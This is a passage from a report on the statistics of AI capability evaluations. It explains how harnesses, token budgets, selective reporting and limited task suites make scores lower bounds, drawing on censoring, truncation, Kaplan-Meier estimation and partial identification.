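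How much the harness changes a score also depends on the model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general office-style tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The harnesses were a simple loop, one that made a plan before acting, and one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed between its best and worst harness by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 points on the harder ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference on the harder questions was 14 points, or 28 after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault.

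Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but the results didn't support this. No single harness was best throughout. Opus did best with the simple loop on the easier questions and worst with it on the harder ones, so an evaluator who chose a harness using the easier questions would have picked the wrong one for the harder ones.

Some of the difference between harnesses in the study may come from the web tool, because the simple loop used a different one from the other two. Luck could also account for much of GPT-5.5's 4-point gap. The gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so luck alone would produce some gap even if all three harnesses were equally good.

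### Why there is no typical gap

The cases so far don't support a standard correction for how much scores rise with more effort. If scores usually rose by half, for example, an official could raise the three evaluators' figure from 6 hours to 9 before comparing it with the 8-hour threshold.

| Model and test | First result | Later result | What changed | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, CyberSecEval 2 buffer overflows (2024) | 5% | 100% | Tools and repeated attempts | Same model and tasks, more attempts |
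| Various models, InterCode-CTF (2024) | 29% and 72% | 95% | Models, harness and attempts | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | Memory of earlier reasoning, compaction | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Memory of earlier reasoning, compaction | Yes, measured by the developer |
| GPT-6 Astra, Erdős problems, one attempt each | 2 of 68 | 3 of 68 | About $550 per attempt, not $300 | Nearly |
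| GPT-6 Astra, Erdős problems, all attempts | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 | Budget, harness and attempts | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions | Worst of three harnesses | 28 points higher | Harness, partly tools | Mostly |
| Claude Opus 4.5, METR's tasks | METR's basic loop | No clear change | Claude Code | Yes |

The size of a gain depends on whether it is measured in points or relative to the starting score. On ARC-AGI-3, much the same change raised Astra's score by 36 points, a little over half its starting score, and Sol's by 25 points, which nearly tripled it. Sol's gain was therefore smaller in points but larger relative to its starting score. The data don't show which measure is right, so an average of the gains would depend on which one the analyst chose.

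A larger problem is selective reporting. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The same is true of work on better harnesses. Teams write up a new harness that triples a score, but usually move on without publishing if a month of work gains only one point.

Selective publication can make the average gain from retesting look much larger than it is. In a hypothetical case, 100 teams each retest a model. Ten of them gain 30 points and the other 90 gain 2 points, so the average gain is 4.8 points. If all ten of the big gains are published but only one in ten of the small ones is, readers see 19 results with an average gain of 16.7 points. That is more than three times the true average, even though every published result is accurate.

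People also choose which scores to investigate. OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3 because Sol's score seemed strangely low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. Tests that produce surprisingly low scores are more likely than most to be flawed, so retesting them tends to show unusually large gains.

Some published rises may also be partly due to luck. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call it "benchmaxxing" to re-run a test under different conditions until the score improves. They were criticising OpenAI, which had changed several of its published scores after Astra's launch. Another researcher replied that scores often change in the last hours before a release, for innocent reasons. Whatever happened in OpenAI's case, reporting the best result from many set-ups inflates a rise, in the same way that reporting the best of many runs inflates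 a score.

For these reasons, the published gains overstate the usual gain. But each rise also understates the full elicitation gap for that model, because the later score is itself only a lower bound. Astra's five Erdős problems are what Epoch found with the money it spent, and Epoch expects that spending more would find more. There's no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

Multiplying the separate effects together doesn't give a reliable total either. As an illustration, *Frontier Lag* takes a strong model's score on a coding benchmark and estimates how much of that performance would remain without reasoning, without tools, with a weaker harness and so on. The product of these factors is about 12% of the original performance. The audit warns that this calculation treats the factors as independent, when in practice one can compensate for another, and that four of them also involve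 a switch to an older model.

The best protection against selective reporting is to commit to a set of comparisons and publish all of them, as Starace did and as METR says it will keep doing with coding tools. Within Starace's study alone, the differences ranged from a few points to 28. Similar results from many models could eventually support a rough range of differences for a given type of test, though it would cover only the harnesses that people had tried.

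### Papers that leave out the conditions

To judge how far a score might rise, a reader needs to know how the evaluator got it, and most academic papers don't give enough detail. The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It relied mostly on abstracts but had usable full texts for about 4,800 of the papers.

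Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the researchers ran the tests. Among those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. In the abstracts, which are all that many people read, that figure was 2.2%. Yet by the audit's estimate, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested.

The best model a paper tested was often not a strong one. About 9% of the papers from 2025 tested nothing better than GPT-3.5. That figure includes papers that said only "ChatGPT", for which the audit had to infer the version. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

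The 10.45 figure is uncertain, partly because few papers gave a test date and the audit generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may be more careful in their choice of model, so the smaller figure may not apply to other papers. A language model did most of the classifying, and human coders checked a sample.

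The audit didn't repeat any of the tests, so it doesn't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation. When a paper reports a failure without stating whether reasoning was on or which tools the model had, readers can't tell whether the model was near its limit or the researchers had left a setting switched off.

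## Censored and truncated data, and where AI tests produce them

When an evaluator stops an unfinished run at 10 million tokens, they know that the model needed more than 10 million to finish the task, but not how many more. Statisticians call such a value censored, meaning that the case is in the data but its value is known only to lie beyond some point. Truncation loses more information, because cases beyond some point are missing from the data, and often nobody knows how many there were.

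In right-censoring, the true value lies above the cut-off. If a bathroom scale stops at 150 kg, a reading of 150 means the person weighs at least that much. In left-censoring, the true value lies below the cut-off. A teacher who finds on the first day of school that a child can already read knows only that the child learned before that day. In interval censoring, the true value lies between two known points. If a car was outside at noon and gone by one o'clock, it left sometime in that hour.

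A fishing net is a simple example of truncation. The crew can measure every fish in the net exactly, but their average size is a poor guide to the fish in the lake, because the small ones swam through the mesh and left no record. If the crew had instead counted the small fish and thrown them back unmeasured, the data would be censored, and much more useful.

### How each enters a likelihood

To fit a statistical model, an analyst calculates how probable the observed data would be under each possible value of an unknown quantity. This probability, as a function of the unknown, is called the likelihood, and the usual estimate is the value that makes it largest. If the cases are independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each case.

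Let f(x) be the probability density at x, which is high where values are common. Let F(x) be the chance that a value is at most x, and S(x) = 1 − F(x) the chance that it is greater.

| What the analyst knows about a case | Its factor in the likelihood |
|---|---|
| The value is exactly x | f(x) |
| The value is more than c (right-censored) | S(c) |
| The value is at most c (left-censored) | F(c) |
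| The value is between a and b (interval-censored) | F(b) − F(a) |
| The value is exactly x, and values above c could never enter the data (truncated) | f(x) / F(c) |

Truncation changes the factor for every case, including those the analyst measured perfectly. Only values up to c could appear, so the analyst divides by F(c) to make their probabilities add up to 1.

James Tobin brought limits of this kind into regression in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables* (1958). He studied household spending on durable goods such as cars. Many households spend nothing in a given year, and spending can't be negative, so a straight line fits the data badly. Tobin assumed that each household has an underlying inclination to buy, which leads to spending only above some level. A household that bought something contributes a density to the likelihood, and one that bought nothing contributes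 the probability that its inclination fell below that level. Economists now call this the tobit model.

Tobin's households really did spend zero, but that figure didn't show how close each one came to buying. Much the same is true of the four models that solved none of Epoch's Erdős problems. Their scores are correct but can't show which model came closest to a proof.

### Six tasks and one cap

Suppose six tasks need 1, 3, 6, 9, 20 and 40 million tokens, and the evaluator stops every run at 10 million. The model finishes the first four tasks and hits the cap on the other two. The evaluator wants to estimate the average number of tokens a task needs.

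| Method | Calculation | Mean, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cap | 79/6 | 13.2 |
| Treat the capped runs as needing exactly 10 million | 39/6 | 6.5 |
| Drop the capped runs | 19/4 | 4.75 |
| Fit an exponential distribution, with the capped runs as censored | 39/4 | 9.75 |

Treating the capped runs as exact replaces 20 and 40 with 10 and 10, which halves the mean. The 6.5 is still the right figure for how many tokens the evaluator will use per task with this cap.

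Dropping the capped runs is worse, because they are always the ones that used the most resources. It also removes any record that there were two of them, which turns censored data into truncated data. METR's human task times may contain this error, since METR averages only the successful attempts. If the people who gave up on a hard task would have needed longer than those who finished it, the average understates how long the task takes. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long overall, because its contractors know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day. The two errors have opposite effects, so the net effect isn't obvious.

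The exponential fit uses the factors from the table above. If θ is the mean, a finished task that took t million tokens contributes (1/θ)·e^(−t/θ), and a capped one contributes e^(−10/θ). Multiplying all six gives

L(θ) = (1/θ)⁴ · e^(−39/θ)

where 39 is the total number of tokens used, in millions, including the capped runs. The likelihood is largest at θ = 39/4 = 9.75. All six runs add to the tokens on top of the fraction, but only the four finished tasks count underneath.

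Under an exponential distribution, a run is equally likely to finish in the next million tokens regardless of how many it has already used. The fit therefore predicts that each capped task will need another 9.75 million tokens, or 19.75 million in all. The estimate is still too low because that total is nearly right for the task that needed 20 million but only about half of what the other needed.

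The fitted mean could also have been too high. The true mean would be 7 million tokens if the two capped tasks had needed 11 and 12 million, and about 337 million if they had needed a billion each. The log would be the same in both cases, so the fit would still give 9.75 million. The fit also assumes that the model would eventually finish every task, which is false if some tasks are beyond its ability.

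If a report instead lists only the four finished tasks, a reader knows that tasks above 10 million tokens are missing, but not how many. With the truncated factor, f(t)/F(10), the same exponential distribution gives a mean of about 33 million tokens and implies that about 11 tasks are missing, when only two are. If any one of the four tasks had needed a million more tokens, there would be no finite estimate. The four finished tasks alone therefore tell the reader almost nothing about the mean, whereas adding the number of runs that hit the cap allows a rough estimate.

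In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier showed how to estimate a distribution from censored data without assuming that it is exponential or has any other particular shape. Their method is now standard in medical trials, where some patients leave early or are still alive when the study ends. Each time a run finishes, the analyst multiplies the share still unfinished by the fraction of the remaining runs that continued. For the six tasks, that gives 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, so one-third of the tasks need more than 9 million tokens. The unfinished share stays at one-third up to the cap of 10 million, where the curve ends. The median is therefore between 6 and 9 million, but the method can't give the mean, which depends on how many tokens the unfinished tasks would need.

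Cut-offs can differ between runs. If a software fault stops one run at 5 million tokens, Kaplan and Meier's method counts it among the unfinished runs up to that point and leaves it out afterwards. This works only if the fault was unrelated to how long the task would have taken.

### Three places where a test can stop

AI tests can produce censored values when a run reaches its token budget, when the suite has no harder tasks, or when the evaluator's elicitation stops improving.

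| What stops | What the evaluator normally records | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The run, at its token budget | That the run hit the limit | Whether the model would have succeeded, and when |
| The suite, at its hardest tasks | How hard those tasks are and how often the model solved them | How the model would do on harder ones |
| The evaluator's elicitation | A score | What a better prompt or harness would have achieved |

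When a token budget or the end of a suite limits a result, the data usually show it, so an analyst can use the right factor. The data seldom show when elicitation was the limit. Suppose an evaluator tries five prompts, the last two add nothing, and the deadline arrives. The report gives the best score, 42%. As a statement about the ceiling for some resource class, it should be "at least 42%", but nothing in the data marks it as censored, whereas in the six-task example the analyst knew which two runs to correct. Anyone who uses the figure as an exact value makes the same mistake as treating a capped run as needing exactly 10 million tokens.

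The logs of individual runs also don't show whether a different prompt would have helped. If a model submits a wrong answer with most of its budget left, the log records an ordinary failure, even if one more sentence in the prompt would have produced a correct answer.

Even a token limit's effect can go unrecorded if the model can see its remaining budget, as GPT-6 Astra could in Epoch's tests. If the model rushes to submit an answer before the limit, the log shows a finished run with a wrong answer rather than a run that ran out of tokens.

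### How much a token budget hides

To measure the effect of token budgets directly, AISI gave models far more tokens than usual and recorded how many tokens each success took (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). A single run therefore shows whether the model would have succeeded at any smaller budget.

The main experiment used six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. After each submission, one condition gave feedback on whether the answer was correct, while the other confirmed only that it had been saved. The team also reused AISI's earlier data on 71 hacking tasks, capped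 at 50 million tokens, and on one simulated network attack, capped at 100 million. In all, the data covered 12 models.

On the hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. AISI's summary for a wider audience, *More compute, more capability*, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and that some tasks needed up to 50 million. All ten models tested on these tasks were still improving at the 50-million cap, so even the results at that cap are lower bounds.

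The effect on time horizons was larger. The strongest models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at AISI's standard budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. These figures apply only to AISI's narrow hacking tasks, and the longest horizons may depend on very few tasks, since 8% of 71 is about six.

A token budget affects time horizons so much because it cuts off long tasks first. AISI measured the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled human, though with a lot of variation. No model completed the simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

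AISI describes the relationship between task length and tokens needed as a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. With an exponent of 1, a task twice as long needs twice the tokens, and with 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. The true relationship could be steeper, because the comparison can't include tasks that no model solved, and those may need the most tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures also suggest a steeper relationship, because they rise much faster than an exponent of 1 allows.

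Small token budgets also make progress look slower. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI had previously estimated that time horizons at 2.5 million tokens were doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate covers a longer period, but as an illustration, a trend 60% steeper would mean doubling about every 2.9 months. A forecast based on the small budget could therefore underestimate both current time horizons and how fast they are growing.

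Extra tokens did not always help. McFadyen and colleagues compared their results with the scores the same runs would have got at each benchmark's usual budget.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
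| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. According to AISI's summary, scores on them improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, scores barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold, so the usual token limit was not holding them down. The FrontierMath gain is the least certain, because the test used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models.

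Some users may not be able to get these higher scores, because the study counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points when the model received feedback and 8.3 when it didn't. The hacking results all came from runs with feedback, which real hackers usually get, but someone asking a medical question often can't check the answer.

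McFadyen and colleagues also had to deal with the error caused by dropping unfinished runs. They wanted to know whether newer models solve tasks with fewer tokens, but this can be measured only on tasks that a model solves. Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so a newer model could look less efficient than an older one even if it used fewer tokens on every task both solved. They repeated the analysis using only tasks that all the models had solved, and the main result held. Newer models were more efficient on four of six benchmarks.

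### Right, wrong or unfinished

Every run in the six-task example would have ended in success if the evaluator had let it continue. Real runs can also end in a wrong answer, and letting the model continue can't change that result as it might for a model that is still working.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, November 2026) treats correct and incorrect answers as competing risks, a term from medical statistics for events that rule each other out, such as death from cancer and death from heart disease. It treats a response that reaches the token limit as right-censored.

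One example is a competition problem that asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. The language model Qwen3-8B answered it correctly in one attempt, using 1,478 tokens. In another attempt it made a mistake in long division, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third it was still checking small primes when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, so nobody knows whether it would have got the right answer.

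The method uses two rates, called hazards. Among responses that are still unfinished after t tokens, h₁(t) is the rate at which they finish correctly and h₂(t) the rate at which they finish incorrectly. Together they determine S(t), the chance that a response is still unfinished after t tokens. The factors in the likelihood are then

- h₁(t) · S(t) for a correct answer after t tokens
- h₂(t) · S(t) for an incorrect answer after t tokens
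- S(C) for a response that reaches the limit C

As before, a finished response contributes a density to the likelihood, now split by outcome, and a capped one contributes the probability of running past the cut-off.

An example with made-up rates shows why wrong answers need their own hazard. Suppose the hazards are constant during a run, at 0.06 per million tokens for a correct answer (h₁) and 0.04 for a wrong one (h₂). After 10 million tokens, about 38% of runs have ended correctly, 25% have ended incorrectly and 37% are unfinished, so the expected success rate within that limit is 38%. An analyst who treats the wrong answers as censored, as if those runs might still succeed, would estimate 45%, and one who counts only finished runs would estimate 60%.

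Jiang and colleagues tested the method on ten model configurations, using competition mathematics problems. They used its predictions to choose a configuration and a token budget for each question in advance. Compared with a strong alternative, this cut the average cost by 53% and lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 96.4%. The saving depends on hypothetical token prices.

The method is useful for capability evaluations because it separates wrong answers from unfinished ones. It makes predictions only up to the token limit, so it doesn't show how the capped responses would have ended. It also treats each wrong answer as final, and the data don't show whether a better prompt would have prevented the mistake in long division.

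### When the suite runs out of tasks

In May 2026, METR reported a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This value is right-censored, so in a likelihood it would contribute the probability that the time horizon exceeds 16 hours.

The limit came from METR's tasks. After enlarging the suite in January, METR reported that it still had only 31 tasks that take people at least 8 hours, up from 14. None took more than 30 hours. By its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

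Unlike a token cap, which stops a run at a definite point, a task suite gradually loses its ability to distinguish between models as they improve. With METR's curve and β at 0.7, the illustrative value from earlier, a model with a 60-hour time horizon would solve 67% of 30-hour tasks. A 600-hour model would solve 95%, and a 6,000-hour model 99.5%. On ten such tasks, the 600-hour and 6,000-hour models would usually differ by one success or none. If a model solved every task in the suite, the fit would give no finite time horizon, because a longer one would always match the data slightly better.

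Near that point the shape of the fitted curve matters a lot, and METR found in March that its curve is highly sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives to that curve lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. A model's results on tasks that take people a minute or less can therefore noticeably change an estimate of whether it can do tasks that take people 12 hours.

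Plotting "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 repeats the mistake that gave 6.5 in the six-task example. If several stronger models were later plotted at 16 too, progress would seem to have stopped, even though the models were improving and the test lacked tasks long enough to show it.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The old suite could not have shown this, because all its tasks were shorter than 40 hours. Faisal puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, compared with about four on the original chart. These figures don't show what Mythos Preview's time horizon was in May, since Astra is a different model.

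The new tasks raise the cut-off, but a stronger model may reach it again. Their lengths are probably also based more on guesses about how long people would take. Newsroom America describes the lengths as estimates, and paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each task would be expensive.

The update also has a task at the opposite extreme, on which every model scored zero because METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. This result is left-censored, so the count of useful designs can't show which model came closest to producing one.

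### What never enters the data

Unlike the cases so far, which all leave at least an unmarked score, truncation leaves no record. In AI testing, it affects tasks, models and results.

METR's earlier suite left out work that software can't score, which Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calls a selection bias. An analyst could correct for the missing tasks by rescaling, as in the likelihood table, but that requires knowing what share of real work the suite leaves out and how success on it compares, and nobody knows either. The omission probably makes scores too high. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. So in the same score, a suite can understate a model's ability by cutting off long runs and overstate it by leaving out messy work.

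Whole models can also be missing from the data. In August 2026, METR's page of time horizons listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. METR attributes this to limited capacity and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It also publishes only estimates it has confidence in, and only for public models. Since the strongest models are the hardest to measure, requiring confidence in the estimates could leave gaps at the top of the chart, where they would hide recent progress the most.

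Unpublished results are the hardest to allow for, because readers can't count them. When teams write up only the harnesses that raised a score, the published cases are like the four finished tasks without the two that hit the cap. Redacted results are slightly easier to allow for, because readers at least know that some evidence is missing. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Naam says that Anthropic forced METR to remove the most compelling evidence.

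Evaluators could turn some of this truncation into censoring with little extra work by listing every model they started to test, every task they rejected and every harness they tried. Readers would then know how many cases are missing, even without a score for any of them. In the six-task example, the estimate was 9.75 million tokens with that count and 33 million without it, and the true value was 13.2 million.

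## When statistics can recover hidden values, and when it cannot

Medical researchers can estimate how long patients live after a treatment, despite the censored cases, because their data normally meet three conditions:

- The records show which patients dropped out of sight, and when.
- The researchers follow some patients for longer than others.
- The time when a patient leaves has nothing to do with how long that patient would have lived, once the researchers allow for known factors such as age.

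### Ten machines

*The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1995) gives ten durations. Suppose they are the years that ten machines spent in service. Five machines failed, after 2, 4.5, 5, 7.5 and 7.8 years. Engineers removed the other five while they still worked, after 1, 1.5, 3.1, 4.2 and 6.1 years. What share of the ten machines would have lasted more than 5 years if the engineers had removed none?

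Eight machines were running just before the failure at 2 years, and seven kept running after it. The failure at 4.5 years left four of five running, and the failure at 5 years left three of four. Kaplan and Meier's method multiplies these fractions, so the result is 7/8 × 4/5 × 3/4, or 52.5%. The answer is much less definite if any of the conditions fails.

| Change to the example | Share that would outlast 5 years |
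|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| The records don't show which machines failed | 30% to 100% |
| The engineers withdraw every machine by year 4 | 0% to 87.5% |
| Withdrawals may depend on a machine's condition | 30% to 70% |

Without a record of which machines failed, an analyst has only ten running times, seven of them 5 years or less. All seven machines may have failed, or the engineers may have withdrawn all seven while they still worked. Only the three machines that ran longer provide firm evidence, so the analyst can only put a lower bound of 30% on the share of machines that last more than 5 years.

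If no machine runs past year 4, the records can't show what happens in year 5, so the method's estimate stops at 7/8.

The last row matters because engineers have good reason to look at a machine before withdrawing it. Bedford and Meilijson remark that only a poor engineer would schedule preventive maintenance without regard to when the part is likely to fail. The same records could come from engineers who withdrew machines just before they broke or from engineers who removed the sturdiest ones to sell. In the first case, the four machines removed before year 5 would all have failed by then, and the true share surviving is 30%. In the second, it could be 70%.

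Researchers can correct for a link between dropout and death when a recorded factor explains it. *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves* (Slud and Rubinstein, 1983) gives an example in which five equally large groups of patients die at different rates, and each group drops out at twice the rate at which it dies. When true survival is 20%, Kaplan and Meier's method estimates 31% if the analyst pools the groups. If the frailest groups are instead the least likely to drop out, it estimates 9%. An analyst who knows each patient's group can remove the error by applying the method within each group and averaging the results.

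These are extreme cases, with roughly two-thirds of the patients censored. Slud and Rubinstein found serious errors only when censoring was both heavy and strongly linked to survival, so a mild link often won't seriously distort a medical study's results.

### Why a run stopped

Censoring is informative when the cut-off is statistically related to the value it hides. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) gives the standard medical example of a patient whose worsening health makes them more likely both to drop out of the study and to die soon. Assuming that such patients survive as long as those who stay makes the treatment look better than it is.

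The reason an AI run stops early may or may not be informative. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) reports 500 runs of an AI agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent finished 163 of them. Another 145 reached a preset step limit, and 192 ended because the agent produced output the software couldn't read.

The step limit was the same whether a run was going well or badly, so an analyst who knows a run's steps so far learns nothing more about its prospects from the fact that it reached the limit. Unreadable output is different because the agent caused it. An agent that garbles a command may also be confused about the task, so these runs would probably have turned out worse than others that had got equally far. Raghu and colleagues excluded all 192 such runs for this reason. Their method would also stop working if a monitor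 ended runs that looked likely to fail, which an evaluator might well do to save money.

The runs capped by the preset limit lasted 30 steps on average, compared with about 10 for the finished runs, and their tasks were probably harder. This difference doesn't violate the assumption, which is only that the limit itself adds no further information. Since no run went beyond the limit, the data couldn't show how the capped runs would have ended. The main analysis scored them all as failures, which Raghu and colleagues describe as pessimistic.

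Whether to exclude the unreadable runs depends on the question. They are failures for someone who will use the same harness, but for someone estimating the model's ceiling they are closer to what METR calls spurious failures, because some might have succeeded if the harness had asked the agent to repeat a garbled command.

### Why a good fit proves nothing

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that analysts cannot, in general, check from the data whether censoring was informative.

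He considered animals exposed to several causes of death. For each cause, an animal has a potential age at death, which is the age at which it would die if no other cause existed. Researchers see only the earliest of these ages and its cause. A censored patient fits the same description if leaving the study is treated as one of the causes.

Tsiatis showed that for any data of this kind, some set of statistically independent potential ages would produce exactly the same data. This holds even if the potential ages are in fact closely linked, and even if the researchers have enough animals to know every frequency precisely. He pointed out that studies often assumed independence and then reported that their calculations matched the observations. The match was no evidence for the assumption, because a model with independent ages can always fit the data.

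The resulting error can be large. In Tsiatis's example, animals that would live long when exposed to one disease tend to die early from the other. In one setting he plotted, 37% of animals exposed only to the first disease would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units). An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14%, no matter how many animals were in the study.

### Reporting every value that fits

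If the data fit many hidden distributions, an analyst can report the whole range of answers instead of choosing one. In 1976 the epidemiologist Arthur Peterson worked out that range for the problem Tsiatis had described. For the ten machines, the share that would outlast 5 years can't be lower than the share still running after 5 years, which is 30%. Nor can it be higher than the share that the engineers did not see fail by then, which is 70%. In general,

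P(still under observation at t) ≤ P(true lifetime exceeds t) ≤ 1 − P(observed failure by t)

Slud and Rubinstein applied these bounds to 167 men from a prostate cancer study who died of cardiovascular causes, 113 of them from heart attacks. They treated the other 54 deaths as censoring and estimated the chance of avoiding a fatal heart attack for 51 months. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 31%, and Peterson's bounds are 17% and 43%.

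The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach into a general method called partial identification. The identified set contains all the values of an unknown quantity that fit the data and the assumptions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains the simplest case, in which some outcomes are missing and the analyst assumes nothing about them. The success rate is lowest if all the missing outcomes are failures and highest if they are all successes, so the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing.

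In the WebShop test, 337 of the 500 runs (67%) ended without an answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 163 finished runs succeeded. If every run had reached an answer, the success rate would have been somewhere between 20% and 87%. Assuming that the unfinished runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the finished ones gives a single figure, 61%, but the data provide no support for that assumption. Running the test 5,000 times would not narrow the range if the same share of runs ended early. A larger sample reduces the effect of luck, but the added runs would have missing outcomes too.

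Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges that are harder to believe. Manski called this the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). Some assumptions are weaker than independence but still narrow the range. For the heart attack data, Slud and Rubinstein also assumed that men lost to other causes would have died of heart attacks at between half and twice the rate of the men who remained. This narrowed the range to between 26% and 36%.

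Another option is to combine sources. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose incomplete records put their patients' survival rates at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%, since only those values fall in all three ranges.

A wide range is useful for finding out how much of a conclusion came from the assumptions. Komiyama and Matsuda used three data sets to compare models that predict how long it takes for an event to happen. Without the assumption of independent censoring, the data supported the usual ranking of the models only for mortgage repayments, where little was censored. The rankings for the other two data sets may still be right, but they depended on an assumption that nobody could check. The usual complaint about these ranges is that they are too wide to be useful. Manski notes that William Cochran,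 who had helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, later thought so too, and Slud and Rubinstein say much the same about Peterson's bounds.

### One score, two unknowns

Evaluators' scores present a harder problem than medical data. Let C be a model's ceiling for some resource class. Let E be the evaluator's limit, the highest score that this evaluator's tasks, tools, budget and skill could have shown even if the model were far more capable. The score is the smaller of the two:

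S = min(C, E)

A medical record is also the smaller of two numbers, the time of death and the time of leaving the study, but it shows which one the researchers saw. A score doesn't show this, and the evaluator usually doesn't know E. Some patients die while researchers are watching, so at least those survival times are exact, but all of the evaluators' scores might be cut off.

Take a score of 6 hours, like those of the three evaluators, and two very different models.

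| | Ceiling, C | Evaluator's limit, E | Score, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 hours | 20 hours | 6 hours |
| Model B | 40 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |

Model A is safely below an 8-hour threshold and Model B is five times above it, but their scores are the same. More runs would make the 6 more precise but wouldn't help tell the two models apart. Any ceiling of 6 hours or more fits the score, because E could be exactly 6. The identified set for C is therefore "6 hours or more". It has a lower bound but no upper bound, as with the ten machines when the records no longer showed which had failed.

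The formula simplifies by treating E as a sharp cut-off. In practice, a poor harness may make a model fail some tasks of every length that it could otherwise complete. A model with a ceiling of 7 hours, tested by an evaluator with a limit of 8 hours, might then score only 5 hours. S would be below both C and E, so it would still be a valid lower bound on the ceiling, but even less informative about how high the ceiling is.

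An official can narrow the range by assuming something about the quality of the test.

| Assumption about the evaluator | Ceilings that fit a score of 6 hours |
|---|---|
| None, except that the score is valid | 6 hours or more |
| Reached at least half of the ceiling | 6 to 12 hours |
| Reached at least 80% of the ceiling | 6 to 7.5 hours |
| Reached the ceiling | exactly 6 hours |

Only the last two assumptions put the model below 8 hours. We can't tell from the score whether either is true, because it would be 6 hours in every row. People who read a score as the model's limit are making the assumption in the last row, often without realising it.

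### Data that would settle it

An evaluator who knows E can compare it with the score. A score below E must be the model's ceiling, and a score equal to E is only a lower bound on that ceiling. Suppose a model with a 9-hour ceiling takes four tests whose limits are known to be 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours. It scores 3, 6, 9 and 9 hours. The last two scores are below their tests' limits, so the ceiling is 9 hours. With only the two shorter tests, the evaluator could conclude only that the ceiling is at least 6 hours.

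The evaluator doesn't need to know the value of E, only that it rose. If E rises and the score stays at 6, then E wasn't holding the score down, so under S = min(C, E) the ceiling C must be 6.

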